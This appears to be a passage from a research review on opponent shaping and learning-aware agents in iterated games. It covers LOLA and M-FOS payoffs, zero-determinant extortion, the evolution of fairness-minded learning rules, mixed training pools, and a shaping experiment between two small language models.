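This formula allows for the widest possible variation between runs, but real results often vary much less. In 50 runs of LOLA against itself, Foerster and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.19, so the standard error of the average is about 0.03. Bootstrapping uses the observed variation by drawing new samples at random from the recorded runs, rebuilding the table from each and counting how often the conclusion changes.

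A brief literature search found no study that applies all these steps to several orders of learning awareness. The calculations below apply the replicator equation to published payoffs and only illustrate what such a study might find.

### What the second order earns

In the prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used, each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Each row shows what one algorithm earned per round on average:

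| | Against order 0 (naive) | Against order 1 (LOLA) | Against order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| Order 1 | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Order 2 | −1.46 | −1.17 | Not reported |

First-order learning awareness (LOLA) brings a large gain, but second-order learners earn less than LOLA learners do against both naive and LOLA opponents. They also lower a LOLA opponent's payoff from −1.04 to −1.14.

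Lu and colleagues later remeasured the pairings of naive learners and LOLA, and all four payoffs were within 0.05 of those in the table. They did not include order 2, so the second-order result comes from a single set of experiments.

Matching pennies has the same payoffs as hide-and-seek, with heads and tails in place of the two hiding places. Foerster and colleagues found that naive learners kept moving between predictable strategies, while 98.8% of LOLA agents learned the equilibrium strategy of playing each side half the time. That strategy is hard to exploit but wins little. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, LOLA won only 0.02 per round from naive learners, whereas M-FOS won 0.20 from naive learners and 0.19 from LOLA. Foerster and colleagues tested order 2 only in the prisoner's dilemma.

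### When naive learners and shapers coexist

Only four payoffs matter when a population contains naive learners and one type of shaper:

- a is what a naive learner earns against a naive learner
- b is what a naive learner earns against a shaper
- c is what a shaper earns against a naive learner
- d is what a shaper earns against a shaper

If x is the share of shapers, a shaper earns (1 − x)c + xd on average and a naive learner earns (1 − x)a + xb. The replicator equation then becomes

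dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − x)(c − a) − x(b − d)]

When shapers are rare, x is close to 0 and they spread if c > a. When they are common, x is close to 1 and naive learners persist if b > d. If both conditions hold, the population settles where the square bracket is zero:

x = (c − a) / ((c − a) + (b − d))

If only the first condition holds, shapers take over, and if only the second holds, they die out. If neither holds, whichever type starts above its threshold share takes over.

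The condition does not compare b with c, so earning more than the opponent in a direct match is neither necessary nor sufficient to satisfy it. For example, order 2 and naive learners both earn −1.46 when they play each other, but order 2 would still spread in a naive population because naive learners earn only −1.99 from each other.

The table below applies the condition to published results. The first row uses payoffs from Foerster and colleagues, and the other rows use payoffs from Lu and colleagues.

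| Game | Shaper | a | b | c | d | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | LOLA | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.28 | −1.04 | Shapers take over |
| Prisoner's dilemma | M-FOS | −1.98 | −2.14 | −0.51 | −1.01 | Shapers take over |
| Matching pennies | LOLA | 0 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | Shapers take over slowly |
| Matching pennies | M-FOS | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | Shapers take over |
| Coin collecting | M-FOS | 4.25 | −24.62 | 44.26 | 20.56 | Shapers take over |
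| Chicken | M-FOS | 0 | −1.03 | 0.97 | −0.01 | Shapers take over |
| Chicken | LOLA | 0 | −0.97 | 0.94 | −85.96 | 1.1% shapers |

In both prisoner's dilemma rows, everyone ends up better off than in a naive population because two shapers mostly cooperate. In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss and two players of the same type break even, so c = −b and a = d = 0. If c is above a, b must be below d, so the two types cannot coexist.

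Naive learners and LOLA agents can coexist in Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, each loses 100. LOLA learns to drive straight, which makes a naive learner swerve. Two LOLA agents both try this and usually crash. The LOLA share of the population therefore settles at 0.94 / (0.94 + 84.99), or 1.1%, where both types earn −0.01.

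This mix may depend on the version of LOLA and its step size. Willi and colleagues found that the approximate version crashed in Chicken, while the exact and higher-order versions swerved if the step size was large. If two LOLA agents always swerved, d would be 0. With the other payoffs unchanged, naive learners would then die out.

### Can order 2 invade order 1?

The same test works for any two types. In a population of LOLA (order-1) agents playing the prisoner's dilemma, a LOLA agent earns −1.04 and a rare order-2 agent earns −1.17. Order 1 is therefore an ESS against order 2, whatever two order-2 agents earn against each other.

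That missing payoff matters if order 2 is already common. Two players cannot average more than −1 each in this game, so order 2 does best if its agents always cooperate with each other. A LOLA agent earns −1.14 against them. Even in this best case, order 2 would have to make up more than 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.14), or 48%, of the population before it started to grow at LOLA's expense. If order-2 agents earned less than −1.14 against each other, order 2 could not grow at LOLA's expense at any share. In a population that starts with equal shares of orders 0, 1 and 2, LOLA takes over even in the best case for order 2.

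The argument depends entirely on a difference of 0.13 between two averages. If each average came from 50 runs with a standard deviation of 0.19, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.04, and chance would be unlikely to explain it. But Foerster and colleagues report no spread for this comparison, and they used only one step size, 0.5. They call the results encouraging and do not claim to have proved that LOLA is the best gradient-based rule.

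### Longer foresight instead of higher order

Foerster and colleagues expected that methods other than gradient steps might exploit LOLA, and M-FOS did. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS earned −0.73 against LOLA, while LOLA earned −2.09, slightly worse than if both had always defected. M-FOS can invade a population of LOLA agents because they earn only −1.09 against each other. Once M-FOS is common, LOLA cannot return, because M-FOS agents earn −1.01 against each other, more than LOLA earns against them. Selection may therefore stop favouring further nesting but still favour agents that plan their influence over more updates.

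How strongly it does so depends on how M-FOS is trained. The figures above come from a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many randomly varied candidates. When Lu and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, M-FOS earned −1.03 against LOLA and LOLA earned −1.02. M-FOS could still invade, but only by a margin of 0.06. Once M-FOS was common, LOLA would earn only 0.01 less than M-FOS, so the remaining LOLA agents would disappear very slowly. Each result comes from ten runs, too few to rule out that the 0.01 difference is due to chance.

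In Chicken, the outcome depends on who commits first. LOLA starts driving straight after a single update, so an M-FOS agent with a random opening does better to swerve. It earned −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When M-FOS could also choose its opening, it earned 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5. LOLA could invade a population of M-FOS agents with random openings, where it would settle at about 1% of the population, but it could not invade when M-FOS agents chose their openings.

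The tables probably overstate how well M-FOS would do in a mixed population. Lu and colleagues trained it separately against each opponent and reported the better of the two optimisers, so its row combines several policies. The replicator equation assumes that a player keeps the same type in every meeting. An M-FOS agent would have to either recognise which algorithm it faced, which raises the question of visibility again, or learn a single policy for the whole mixture.

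Shaping can also help the opponent more than the shaper. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) tested M-FOS and a simplified successor, Shaper, in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating or defecting takes a series of moves. Over 100 runs, M-FOS averaged 15.5 per episode and its naive opponents 23.9. Shaper averaged 22.4 and its opponents 21.5. By the mixing condition, naive learners would persist alongside M-FOS in this game if two M-FOS agents playing each other earned less than 23.9 each.

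## Extortion, resistance to it and selection on learning rules

According to *AI Finds A Way*, M-FOS agents independently discovered a form of extortion that human theorists had identified only within the last fifteen years. Extortion doesn't require long planning, since *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player can extort a learning opponent with four fixed probabilities.

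### Fixing the ratio of the gains

Suppose Ann and Bob play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Call whatever a player earns above 1 that player's gain. Ann can force her average gain to be χ times Bob's:

A − 1 = χ(B − 1)

Here A and B are their average payoffs, and χ is the extortion factor. To enforce the relation, Ann cooperates in the next round with probability

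p = m + φ[(a − 1) − χ(b − 1)]

The value of m is 1 if she cooperated in the last round and 0 if she defected, a and b are what she and Bob earned in it, and φ is a positive number small enough to keep p between 0 and 1. If χ is 3, φ can be at most 1/13. Half of that gives these probabilities:

| Last round | (a − 1) − 3(b − 1) | Chance that Ann cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −4 | 22/26, or 85% |
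| Only Ann cooperated | −13 | 13/26, or 50% |
| Only Bob cooperated | 7 | 7/26, or 27% |
| Both defected | 0 | 0% |

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof that this works. The difference p − m is the expected change in m from one round to the next. Since m is always 0 or 1, these changes average out to zero over a long game. The expression in square brackets must then average zero too, which is the relation Ann wanted. The proof holds whatever strategy Bob uses. Press and Dyson's own proof sets a determinant to zero, so they called these zero-determinant strategies.

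If Bob always cooperates, Ann cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, and she earns 3.73 while he earns 1.91. If he always defects, both earn 1. Bob therefore does best by cooperating fully, even though Ann gains 2.73 from it, three times his gain of 0.91. Raising χ to 5 would increase her payoff to 3.94 and reduce his to 1.59. As χ grows without limit, her payoff approaches 4.33 and his approaches 1, which in the limit leaves him no reason to cooperate.

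Other zero-determinant strategies hold the opponent's payoff at a chosen value between 1 and 3, whatever the opponent does. No such strategy lets players fix their own payoff.

### Adapting to an extortioner or reasoning about one

Press and Dyson call Bob an "evolutionary" player if he adjusts his strategy to raise his own payoff without considering Ann's payoff or strategy, as a naive learner does. In ten simulated runs with χ at 5, Bob improved his strategy in small steps and always ended up giving Ann the maximum payoff of 3.94. Press and Dyson did not prove that this must happen, but they found no exceptions in many more runs. Against such an opponent, they write, Ann can leave her strategy in place. A longer memory than Ann's would not help Bob, because any strategy that uses it gets the same results against her as some strategy that remembers only what she does.

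In their terms, Bob has a theory of mind if he thinks Ann has a strategy that she could change in response to him. He can then refuse to cooperate, reducing both their payoffs, in the hope that she will lower χ. This turns the repeated game into an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

Refusing extortion works only if Ann is paying attention. If she has stopped responding to Bob's play, a Bob who understands her can do no better than one who merely adapts. The value of this first step of reasoning therefore depends on whether the opponent can still respond. An opponent who can't has the same commitment advantage as a visibly shallow player.

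### Winning every match but not the population

Two extortioners with χ = 3 each earn only 1 when they play each other, because each one's gain above 1 would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. The table applies the replicator equation to an extortioner and one other strategy at a time. Pavlov, the rule from Heller's model, cooperates unless the players' last choices differed.

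| Other strategy | Extortioner earns from it | It earns from the extortioner | It earns from its own kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 1 | Drift |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 3 | Tit-for-tat takes over |
| Pavlov | 2.36 | 1.45 | 3 | Pavlov takes over |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3 | 44% extortioners |

The extortioner never earns less than its opponent, yet it displaces none of these strategies. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) found the same for a zero-determinant strategy that holds every opponent's payoff at 2. It beats pavlov by 2.45 to 2, but players using it earn only 2 from each other, while pavlov players earn 3 from each other.

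Adami and Hintze also considered players who recognise their own kind by a tag, cooperate with each other and use the zero-determinant strategy on everyone else. Against players who always defect, this type takes over once it exceeds 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve ways to get past this recognition, for example by copying the tag.

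Extortion does better in very small populations. In a population of M players, with one pavlov player and M − 1 extortioners, the pavlov player gains in each of its M − 1 matches. Each extortioner gains χ times as much, but only in its single match with the pavlov player. The pavlov player therefore gains more in total than each extortioner if M is greater than 1 + χ. When Hilbe and colleagues let players use any strategy based on the last round, selection no longer favoured extortion in populations of more than about ten.

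In larger populations, extortioners can help cooperation to start. Hilbe and colleagues used a version of the game in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 3. A lone pavlov player loses 0.5 per round among players who always defect, so pavlov cannot spread. Extortioners can become common among defectors by drift, since the two earn the same. Once they are common, a lone pavlov player gains 0.42 per round if χ is 2, and pavlov can spread. Tit-for-tat can also help cooperation to start in this way.

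Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a group of zero-determinant strategies that do well in the long run. A generous player also fixes a ratio, but it is a ratio of losses compared with mutual cooperation, and the generous player takes the larger loss. In a population of N players under weak selection, such a strategy resists every alternative if the opponent's loss is at least this share of the generous player's:

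(N + 1)/(2N − 1)

For 100 players, the share is 51%, so a player may accept a loss of up to almost twice the opponent's. In simulations where a new strategy could be any rule based on the last round, populations spent over 100 times longer near these generous strategies than expected by chance.

Extortion can last in a large population if extortioners never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts playing against symbionts, organisms that live inside them, with each group evolving separately. When both groups evolved at the same speed, both ended up always defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, they did the adapting, so the hosts came to extort them and took more than 90% of the gains.

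### Resistance without deeper reasoning

Press and Dyson held the extortioner's strategy fixed and let the opponent learn. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed the roles. They call a fixed strategy "unbending" if an extortioner playing against it earns less as the extortion factor χ increases. All generous zero-determinant strategies are unbending.

Suppose Bob accepts 1.5 times Ann's loss compared with mutual cooperation. His rule and hers each fix a relation between their payoffs, and only one pair of payoffs satisfies both:

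| Ann's extortion factor | Ann earns if Bob always cooperates | Ann earns if Bob is generous | Bob earns if he is generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.86 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.77 | 1.15 |

In a single match, being unbending brings fairness only if the extortioner adapts. If Ann adjusts χ to raise her own payoff, she lowers χ to 1 and both earn 3. Bob doesn't need to know what she is doing or why. But if she keeps χ at 3, Bob earns 1.29, when he could have earned 1.91 by giving in.

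Selection can favour unbending players even when extortioners never adapt. One unbending strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation, never after exploiting the other player, 52% of the time after being exploited, and 12% of the time after mutual defection. Against an extortioner with an extortion factor χ of 2, it earns 1.5 and the extortioner earns 2. Two players using the unbending strategy earn 3 each, while two extortioners earn 1 each. Chen and Fu show that selection favours this strategy over the extortioner in any population of at least three.

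People resist extortion too. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with extortionate and generous opponents. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortioners, who therefore earned less than the generous players, though still more than each of their human opponents.

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalysed an experiment in which people did not know they were playing against a program. Participants cooperated in about 31% of the first three rounds. In the last three, they cooperated 85% of the time against a strongly generous program and 33% against a strongly extortionate one, although full cooperation would have earned them the most against either. This difference in cooperation disappeared in games where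 people knew they faced a computer.

McAvoy and colleagues attribute this to a concern for fairness, which people may not feel towards a machine. Another explanation, based on Press and Dyson's argument, is that punishing a program that cannot respond is pointless. Either explanation would fit a later experiment, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, in which extortion earned more than generosity when games were long and people knew they were playing a computer.

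### When selfish learning loses

So far, selection has acted on fixed strategies. McAvoy and colleagues let it act on the rules by which players learn. They compared two rules, both of which repeatedly consider a small random change to the player's current strategy:

- A selfish learner accepts the change if it raises the learner's own payoff.
- A fairness-minded learner sometimes accepts it if it raises the two players' total payoff, and at other times if it narrows the gap between them. The wider the current gap, the more weight narrowing it gets.

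In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in about 6% of runs and mostly ended up defecting. When a fairness-minded learner replaced one of them, most pairs cooperated, even if both players began by always defecting. When both always defect, their payoffs are equal, so the fairness-minded learner tries to raise the total and starts to cooperate now and then. Once it cooperates mainly in response to cooperation, the selfish learner also earns more by cooperating. The fairness-minded learner changes what the other learns without anticipating the other's next update, so it has no learning awareness of any order.

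Which rule spreads depends on how long pairs learn before selection compares their payoffs:

| Learning steps before selection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning takes over |
| About 20 to 60 | Either can win, depending on the starting shares |
| More than about 60 | Fairness-minded learning takes over |

With enough learning steps, fairness-minded learners also take over in the stag hunt, where cooperating is beneficial only if the other player also cooperates. Selfish learning can persist in games such as the battle of the sexes, where selfish learners reach the highest total payoff. They may divide this total unequally, but selection acts only on the average payoff.

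Learners need both aims, because selfish partners exploited those who cared only about the total payoff, and those who cared only about equality ended up with equal but low payoffs. The evolutionary comparison covers only two rules, so it shows that selfish learning can be displaced, but it does not show that the fairness-minded rule could resist invasion by every other rule.

Selfish learners can also come to cooperate if they learn at different speeds. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 selfish learners who all played each other. Each learner had one probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and another after the other player defected. Let r be the first probability minus the second. Each extra act of cooperation lowers a learner's own payoff by c and gives the other player b, whose response then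 returns br to the learner. Cooperating more therefore raises a learner's payoff when the other player's r is above c/b.

In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, the whole population ended up defecting when everyone had a learning rate of 0.2. When rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, the population settled on generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. In both cases everyone first stopped forgiving defections. But in the population with varied rates, slow learners who had started out returning cooperation were still doing so at that point, which made it profitable for others to cooperate with them. Each learner's rate was fixed, so the model doesn't show whether selection would preserve the variation in rates.

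### Noisy learners

A learner who often picks the worse option would seem certain to lose out. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, found that this depends on the game. In their model, two players repeatedly get the chance to switch between two options. If switching would change a player's payoff by d, the player switches with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd))

Here β is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. At zero, the player chooses between the two options with equal probability, and at very high values the player always takes the better one. Sensitivity is inherited and carries no direct fitness penalty.

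In most prisoner's dilemmas, selection raises β without limit, and average payoffs fall as players get better at defecting. In one snowdrift game, β stops rising at 5.58. A player with this sensitivity chooses an option worth 0.5 more than the alternative 94% of the time, but one worth 0.1 more only 64% of the time.

In that game, both players earn 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0.1 and the defector 1.5. Suppose Ann has a β of 2, Bob has a β of 16, and only Ann is cooperating. Defecting would lower her payoff by only 0.1, so she switches 45% of the time when she gets the chance. Bob then earns nothing and can gain 0.1 by cooperating, which he does 83% of the time. Ann now earns 1.5 and would lose 0.5 by cooperating again, so she switches back only 27% of the time. Her noisy choices move the pair towards the outcome she prefers because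 Bob reliably adjusts to them.

In a stag hunt, the population's sensitivity (β) reached 3.01, and then the population split into one group that evolved towards choosing almost at random and another that evolved towards choosing the better option nearly every time. Two sensitive players get stuck in mutual defection, but a partner who chooses almost at random sometimes gets the pair out of it. Average payoffs eventually rose after the split. The split happens only in stag hunts where defecting is risk-dominant. Couto and colleagues tested four other learning rules, and under each, sensitivity stopped rising in some games.

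### Wrong beliefs that pay

Learners can also gain by misunderstanding the game. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies players who learn from data but rule out the truth from the start. In one example, two firms each choose how much of the same product to make. If the profit per unit is 12 minus the firms' total output, two firms that understand this each make 4 units and earn 16.

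Now suppose a rare newcomer believes that each extra unit lowers the price by 0.5, and estimates the rest from the prices it sees. It makes 6 units, its rival cuts back to 3, and the newcomer earns 18. It never discovers its mistake, because it has concluded that the profit per unit is 7.5 minus half of total output, which at 9 units gives 3, the profit per unit it observes. A rare newcomer does better than firms with correct beliefs whenever it believes that an extra unit lowers the price by more than 0.25 but less than the true value of 1.

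He and Libgober's equations imply that when every firm holds the wrong belief, each earns about 11.5, while a firm with the correct belief would earn only 10.2. The mistake can therefore persist even though it leaves everyone worse off.

The most successful newcomer in this example does not need any beliefs about its rival. It believes that the price depends only on its own output, in a way that makes producing 6 units look best, and it too earns 18. A fixed belief like this works when there is only one game. For players who face several games that call for different commitments, He and Libgober give conditions under which only a wrong model that still learns from data can beat the correct one.

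All these gains depend on players being able to tell which kind of opponent they face, as the firm with the correct model does when it cuts its output. He and Libgober point out that if players could never tell, there were only one game, and players knew how often their opponents used each strategy, no player with a wrong model could earn more than one with the correct model. Both would face the same mix of opponents, and the player with the correct model would already be giving the best response to it.

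## Training groups that mix naive and learning-aware agents

The mix of opponents affects how learning agents behave as well as what they earn, because they learn from whoever they meet. Researchers have varied this mix either by putting several shapers and naive learners into the same game or by changing how often an agent trains against each kind of opponent.

### Three to five players in one game

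In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) used Shaper, the simplified successor of M-FOS, to extend opponent shaping to groups of three, four and five players. In each episode, the group plays 100 rounds, and in each round every player cooperates or defects. The naive learners update their behaviour after every episode, while the shapers learn as M-FOS does, from their total payoff over many episodes, here 1,000.

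In the group version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 and adds 2 to every other player's payoff. If everyone cooperates instead of defecting, each player gains 3 in a group of three and 7 in a group of five.

The total payoff was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When most players were shapers, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that the total fell. The fraction is approximate because a group of four or five players can only come close to a third, with one or two shapers.

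Other games gave different results:

| Game | Rules | Effect of adding shapers |
|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift | Those who clear the road share a fixed cost, and everyone benefits if at least one player does it | The total rises, because shapers find it easier to leave the work to a naive learner |
| Tragedy of the commons | Cooperating costs 3, and everyone gets 5 if enough players cooperate | Generally no rise |
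| Stag hunt | Hunting costs 3, and in a group of three each hunter adds 2 to everyone's payoff if at least two hunt | Generally no rise |

Shapers struggled when most of the group had to cooperate. But two shapers succeeded in a group of three, where one of them cooperated and the other defected.

A single shaper exploited its naive partners in every three-player game but had mixed success in larger groups. Group size was not the only reason. The tragedy of the commons requires three cooperators in groups of both four and five. Players who choose at random reach that number 31% of the time in groups of four and 50% in groups of five, so the larger group is more likely to discover the benefit of cooperating by chance.

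### Why the best mix may not last

Souly and colleagues chose the number of shapers in each group, so their results do not show which mix selection would produce. A hypothetical example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that in the three-player prisoner's dilemma, shapers always defect and get every naive learner to cooperate, while three naive learners all defect. Counting from what each player gets when everyone defects, the payoffs are:

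| Shapers in the group | Each shaper | Each naive learner | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | – | 0 |

The group's total payoff is highest when one of its three members is a shaper. But a naive learner would always gain by becoming a shaper. Its payoff would rise from 0 to 4 in a group with no shapers, from 1 to 2 in a group that already has one, and from −1 to 0 in a group that already has two. If groups form at random, shapers therefore take over the population, and the total falls to 0. If shapers cooperated with one another, the total would instead rise to 9.

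Souly and colleagues' training method may also have made their shapers better at working together. They created many groups of shapers, kept the most successful groups and never exchanged members between groups. A shaper that gives up some of its own payoff to help the rest of its group can survive this process, but it might die out if shapers competed individually.

### From extortion to cooperation

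Shapers that exploit naive learners can learn to cooperate with each other. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) studied how this happens in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. The learning-aware agents remember 20 successive games of ten rounds each and update their parameters only after all 20. Naive learners remember only the current game and update after each one.

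Meulemans and colleagues propose the following sequence:

1. Naive learners make shaping worthwhile. An agent that always defects can gain by sometimes cooperating after a naive learner has cooperated, because this teaches the naive learner to cooperate more. The agent ends up with a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion.
2. Extortioners then meet each other. An extortioner rewards cooperation, even if unfairly. In the earlier example with an extortion factor of 3, Ann's opponent earned 1.91 by always cooperating and only 1 by always defecting. Two extortioners therefore each have a reason to cooperate more.
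3. As both respond to this pressure, their strategies become cooperative.

In a mixed pool, agents face both pressures at once. Playing against naive learners pushes them from constant defection towards extortion, while playing against other learning-aware agents pushes them from extortion towards cooperation.

Meulemans and colleagues found this first with simple strategies whose payoffs they could calculate exactly, and then with neural networks. In the neural network experiment, four learning-aware agents trained together, and each met a naive learner in 75% of its encounters. The learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with each other and extort naive learners, although they had to work out from past play which kind of agent they faced.

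Neither constant defection nor tit-for-tat was an equilibrium in the mixed pool. Agents that started with tit-for-tat moved away from it because a slightly different strategy shaped naive learners faster, but they still cooperated fully with each other.

Similar behaviour appeared in a game where two players pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a polluted river. Players can also freeze each other for a few moves. Agents from the mixed pool divided the cleaning more equally and froze each other less often than agents trained with other methods.

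Training in a mixed pool was not enough by itself to produce cooperation. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same neural network with a version of the M-FOS learning rule, the whole group defected. That rule gives the current game too much weight compared with later ones, so the agents hardly learn to shape other agents' learning. But when one of these agents trained with an agent that used the new method, the two cooperated and earned about 0.85 each.

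### Learners and shapers in one agent

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that a separate population of naive learners is unnecessary. Their agents played a 100-round iterated prisoner's dilemma, facing another learning agent in half of the games and a fixed strategy defined by five randomly drawn probabilities in the other half.

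Agents did not know whom they were facing, so they learned to infer the opponent's strategy during the game and adapt to it. They do this with fixed parameters, which change only between games. An agent is therefore like a naive learner within a game, since an opponent can exploit the way it adapts, and like a shaper over many games, as its parameters change to exploit others. The numbered orders of learning awareness do not fit such an agent well.

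Weis and colleagues also tested the sequence one step at a time. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to adapt within a game. When the researchers froze its parameters and trained a second agent against it, the second agent learned to extort it. Two extortioners then learned to cooperate when trained against each other. With a standard reinforcement learning method, however, some of these pairs later returned to defection.

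### Removing the naive learners

When Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners, the remaining learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection. Each of them keeps its parameters fixed for all 20 games, so none can observe another learning. They therefore get no evidence that rewarding cooperation now would make an opponent more cooperative later.

Weis and colleagues similarly found that agents ended up defecting if they trained without the fixed strategies. Agents also ended up defecting if they received information about their opponent at the start of each game, because they then had no need to adapt during the game. Without that adaptation, there was no opportunity for extortion and no pressure towards cooperation. Identifying opponents therefore prevented agents from learning to cooperate, whereas in Heller's model cooperation was stable only if players recognised each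 other some of the time.

LOLA agents can learn to cooperate without naive learners in their training group because each agent imagines its opponent taking naive learning steps. The imagined opponent starts from the real opponent's current strategy and stays close to it if it takes only a few steps. After 20 steps, it has moved far enough that the agent is effectively planning against a naive learner. Meulemans and colleagues found that two agents looking this far ahead tried to extort each other and earned little. Looking further ahead therefore hurt both players, though giving more weight to the opponent's current strategy improved their payoffs.

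Variety can also help much simpler learners. Wolfe and Plotkin found that selfish learners with more varied learning rates could keep cooperating when the benefit of cooperation was smaller relative to its cost, in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. When they disturbed populations that had settled on generous tit-for-tat, the populations recovered in all 500 simulations with varied rates and in none of the 500 with a single rate.

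The evidence for mixed pools still needs independent confirmation. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method of Meulemans and colleagues, who had not released their code. The rebuilt version learned to exploit naive learners, as originally reported, but did not reproduce the results from the mixed pool.

### Would selection keep the naive learners?

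In the mixed-pool experiments, researchers kept including naive learners or fixed strategies however badly they did, which selection probably would not do. In the game used by Meulemans and colleagues, two naive learners eventually earn about 0 each, so a rare extortioner that gains anything from them can spread. Once learning-aware agents are common, they earn nearly 1 from each other. A naive learner facing an extortioner earns less than that, because two players cannot average more than 1 and the extortioner gets the larger share. Naive learners would therefore disappear, by the mixing condition for two types.

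Agents that had already learned to cooperate might keep cooperating after naive learners disappeared. But new agents would train without naive learners, and in the experiments such agents learned to defect. Selection could therefore remove the mix of agents that made cooperation possible. All of these experiments kept the shares of naive and learning-aware agents fixed, so they do not show whether this would happen or whether naive learners could later return.

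### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested shaping with two copies of Gemma 2, a small Google language model with about two billion parameters. The models read a description of the game and the latest outcome, and answered with a single letter. The naive copy updated its parameters after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after every five episodes, and its prompt also included a count of all earlier outcomes.

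After training, average payoffs per round were:

| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The naive learner cooperated almost all the time with a shaper that almost always defected. The shaper had cooperated more at first but gradually shifted to defection.

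This goes beyond Press and Dyson's extortion, which never leaves an opponent with less than the payoff for mutual defection. The naive learner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so it had not learned the best response. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured these payoffs after training ended, and a naive learner that kept training might have started to defect again.

The shaper's extra information did not explain its success. When a naive learner received a count of earlier outcomes from the current episode, both players still earned 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper also succeeded against naive learners that started out cooperating about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

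In the stag hunt, the naive learner gained as much as the shaper. Two naive learners usually chose the safe option of hunting hares, while the shaper led its partner to hunt stags. Shaping can therefore help both players when they want the same outcome.

Garcia Segura and colleagues did not pair two shapers, but the prisoner's dilemma payoffs are enough to predict which type would spread. Two identical shapers would average at least 1 each whatever they did, compared with 0.10 for a naive learner facing a shaper, so shapers would take over. In Chicken, the outcome depends on how two shapers would fare against each other, because each player loses 5 in a crash. If they always crashed, the population would settle at 14% shapers, but if they averaged more than 1.01, shapers would take over.

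As with M-FOS, the shapers might do worse in a mixed population than against the opponent they trained with. The experiments also used only one small model that chose between two letters, so they do not show how models would shape each other if they could negotiate.

### A learned rule that resists invasion

Lee and colleagues used a mixed pool to train the rule by which an agent updates its strategy. The pool was 40% copies of the agent, 40% naive learners, 10% players that almost always cooperated and 10% players that almost always defected. The resulting rule, DUOS, uses only the agent's own payoffs and experience.

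In a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Ann and Bob's, DUOS earned 3.96 against a naive learner, which earned 0.90. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 93% of rounds. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS using its final strategy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds. The shaping therefore depended on how DUOS changed its strategy over time.

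Two DUOS agents mostly cooperated and earned 2.93 each. Training credited each copy with the average of both copies' payoffs, so this result does not show that self-interest alone produced cooperation.

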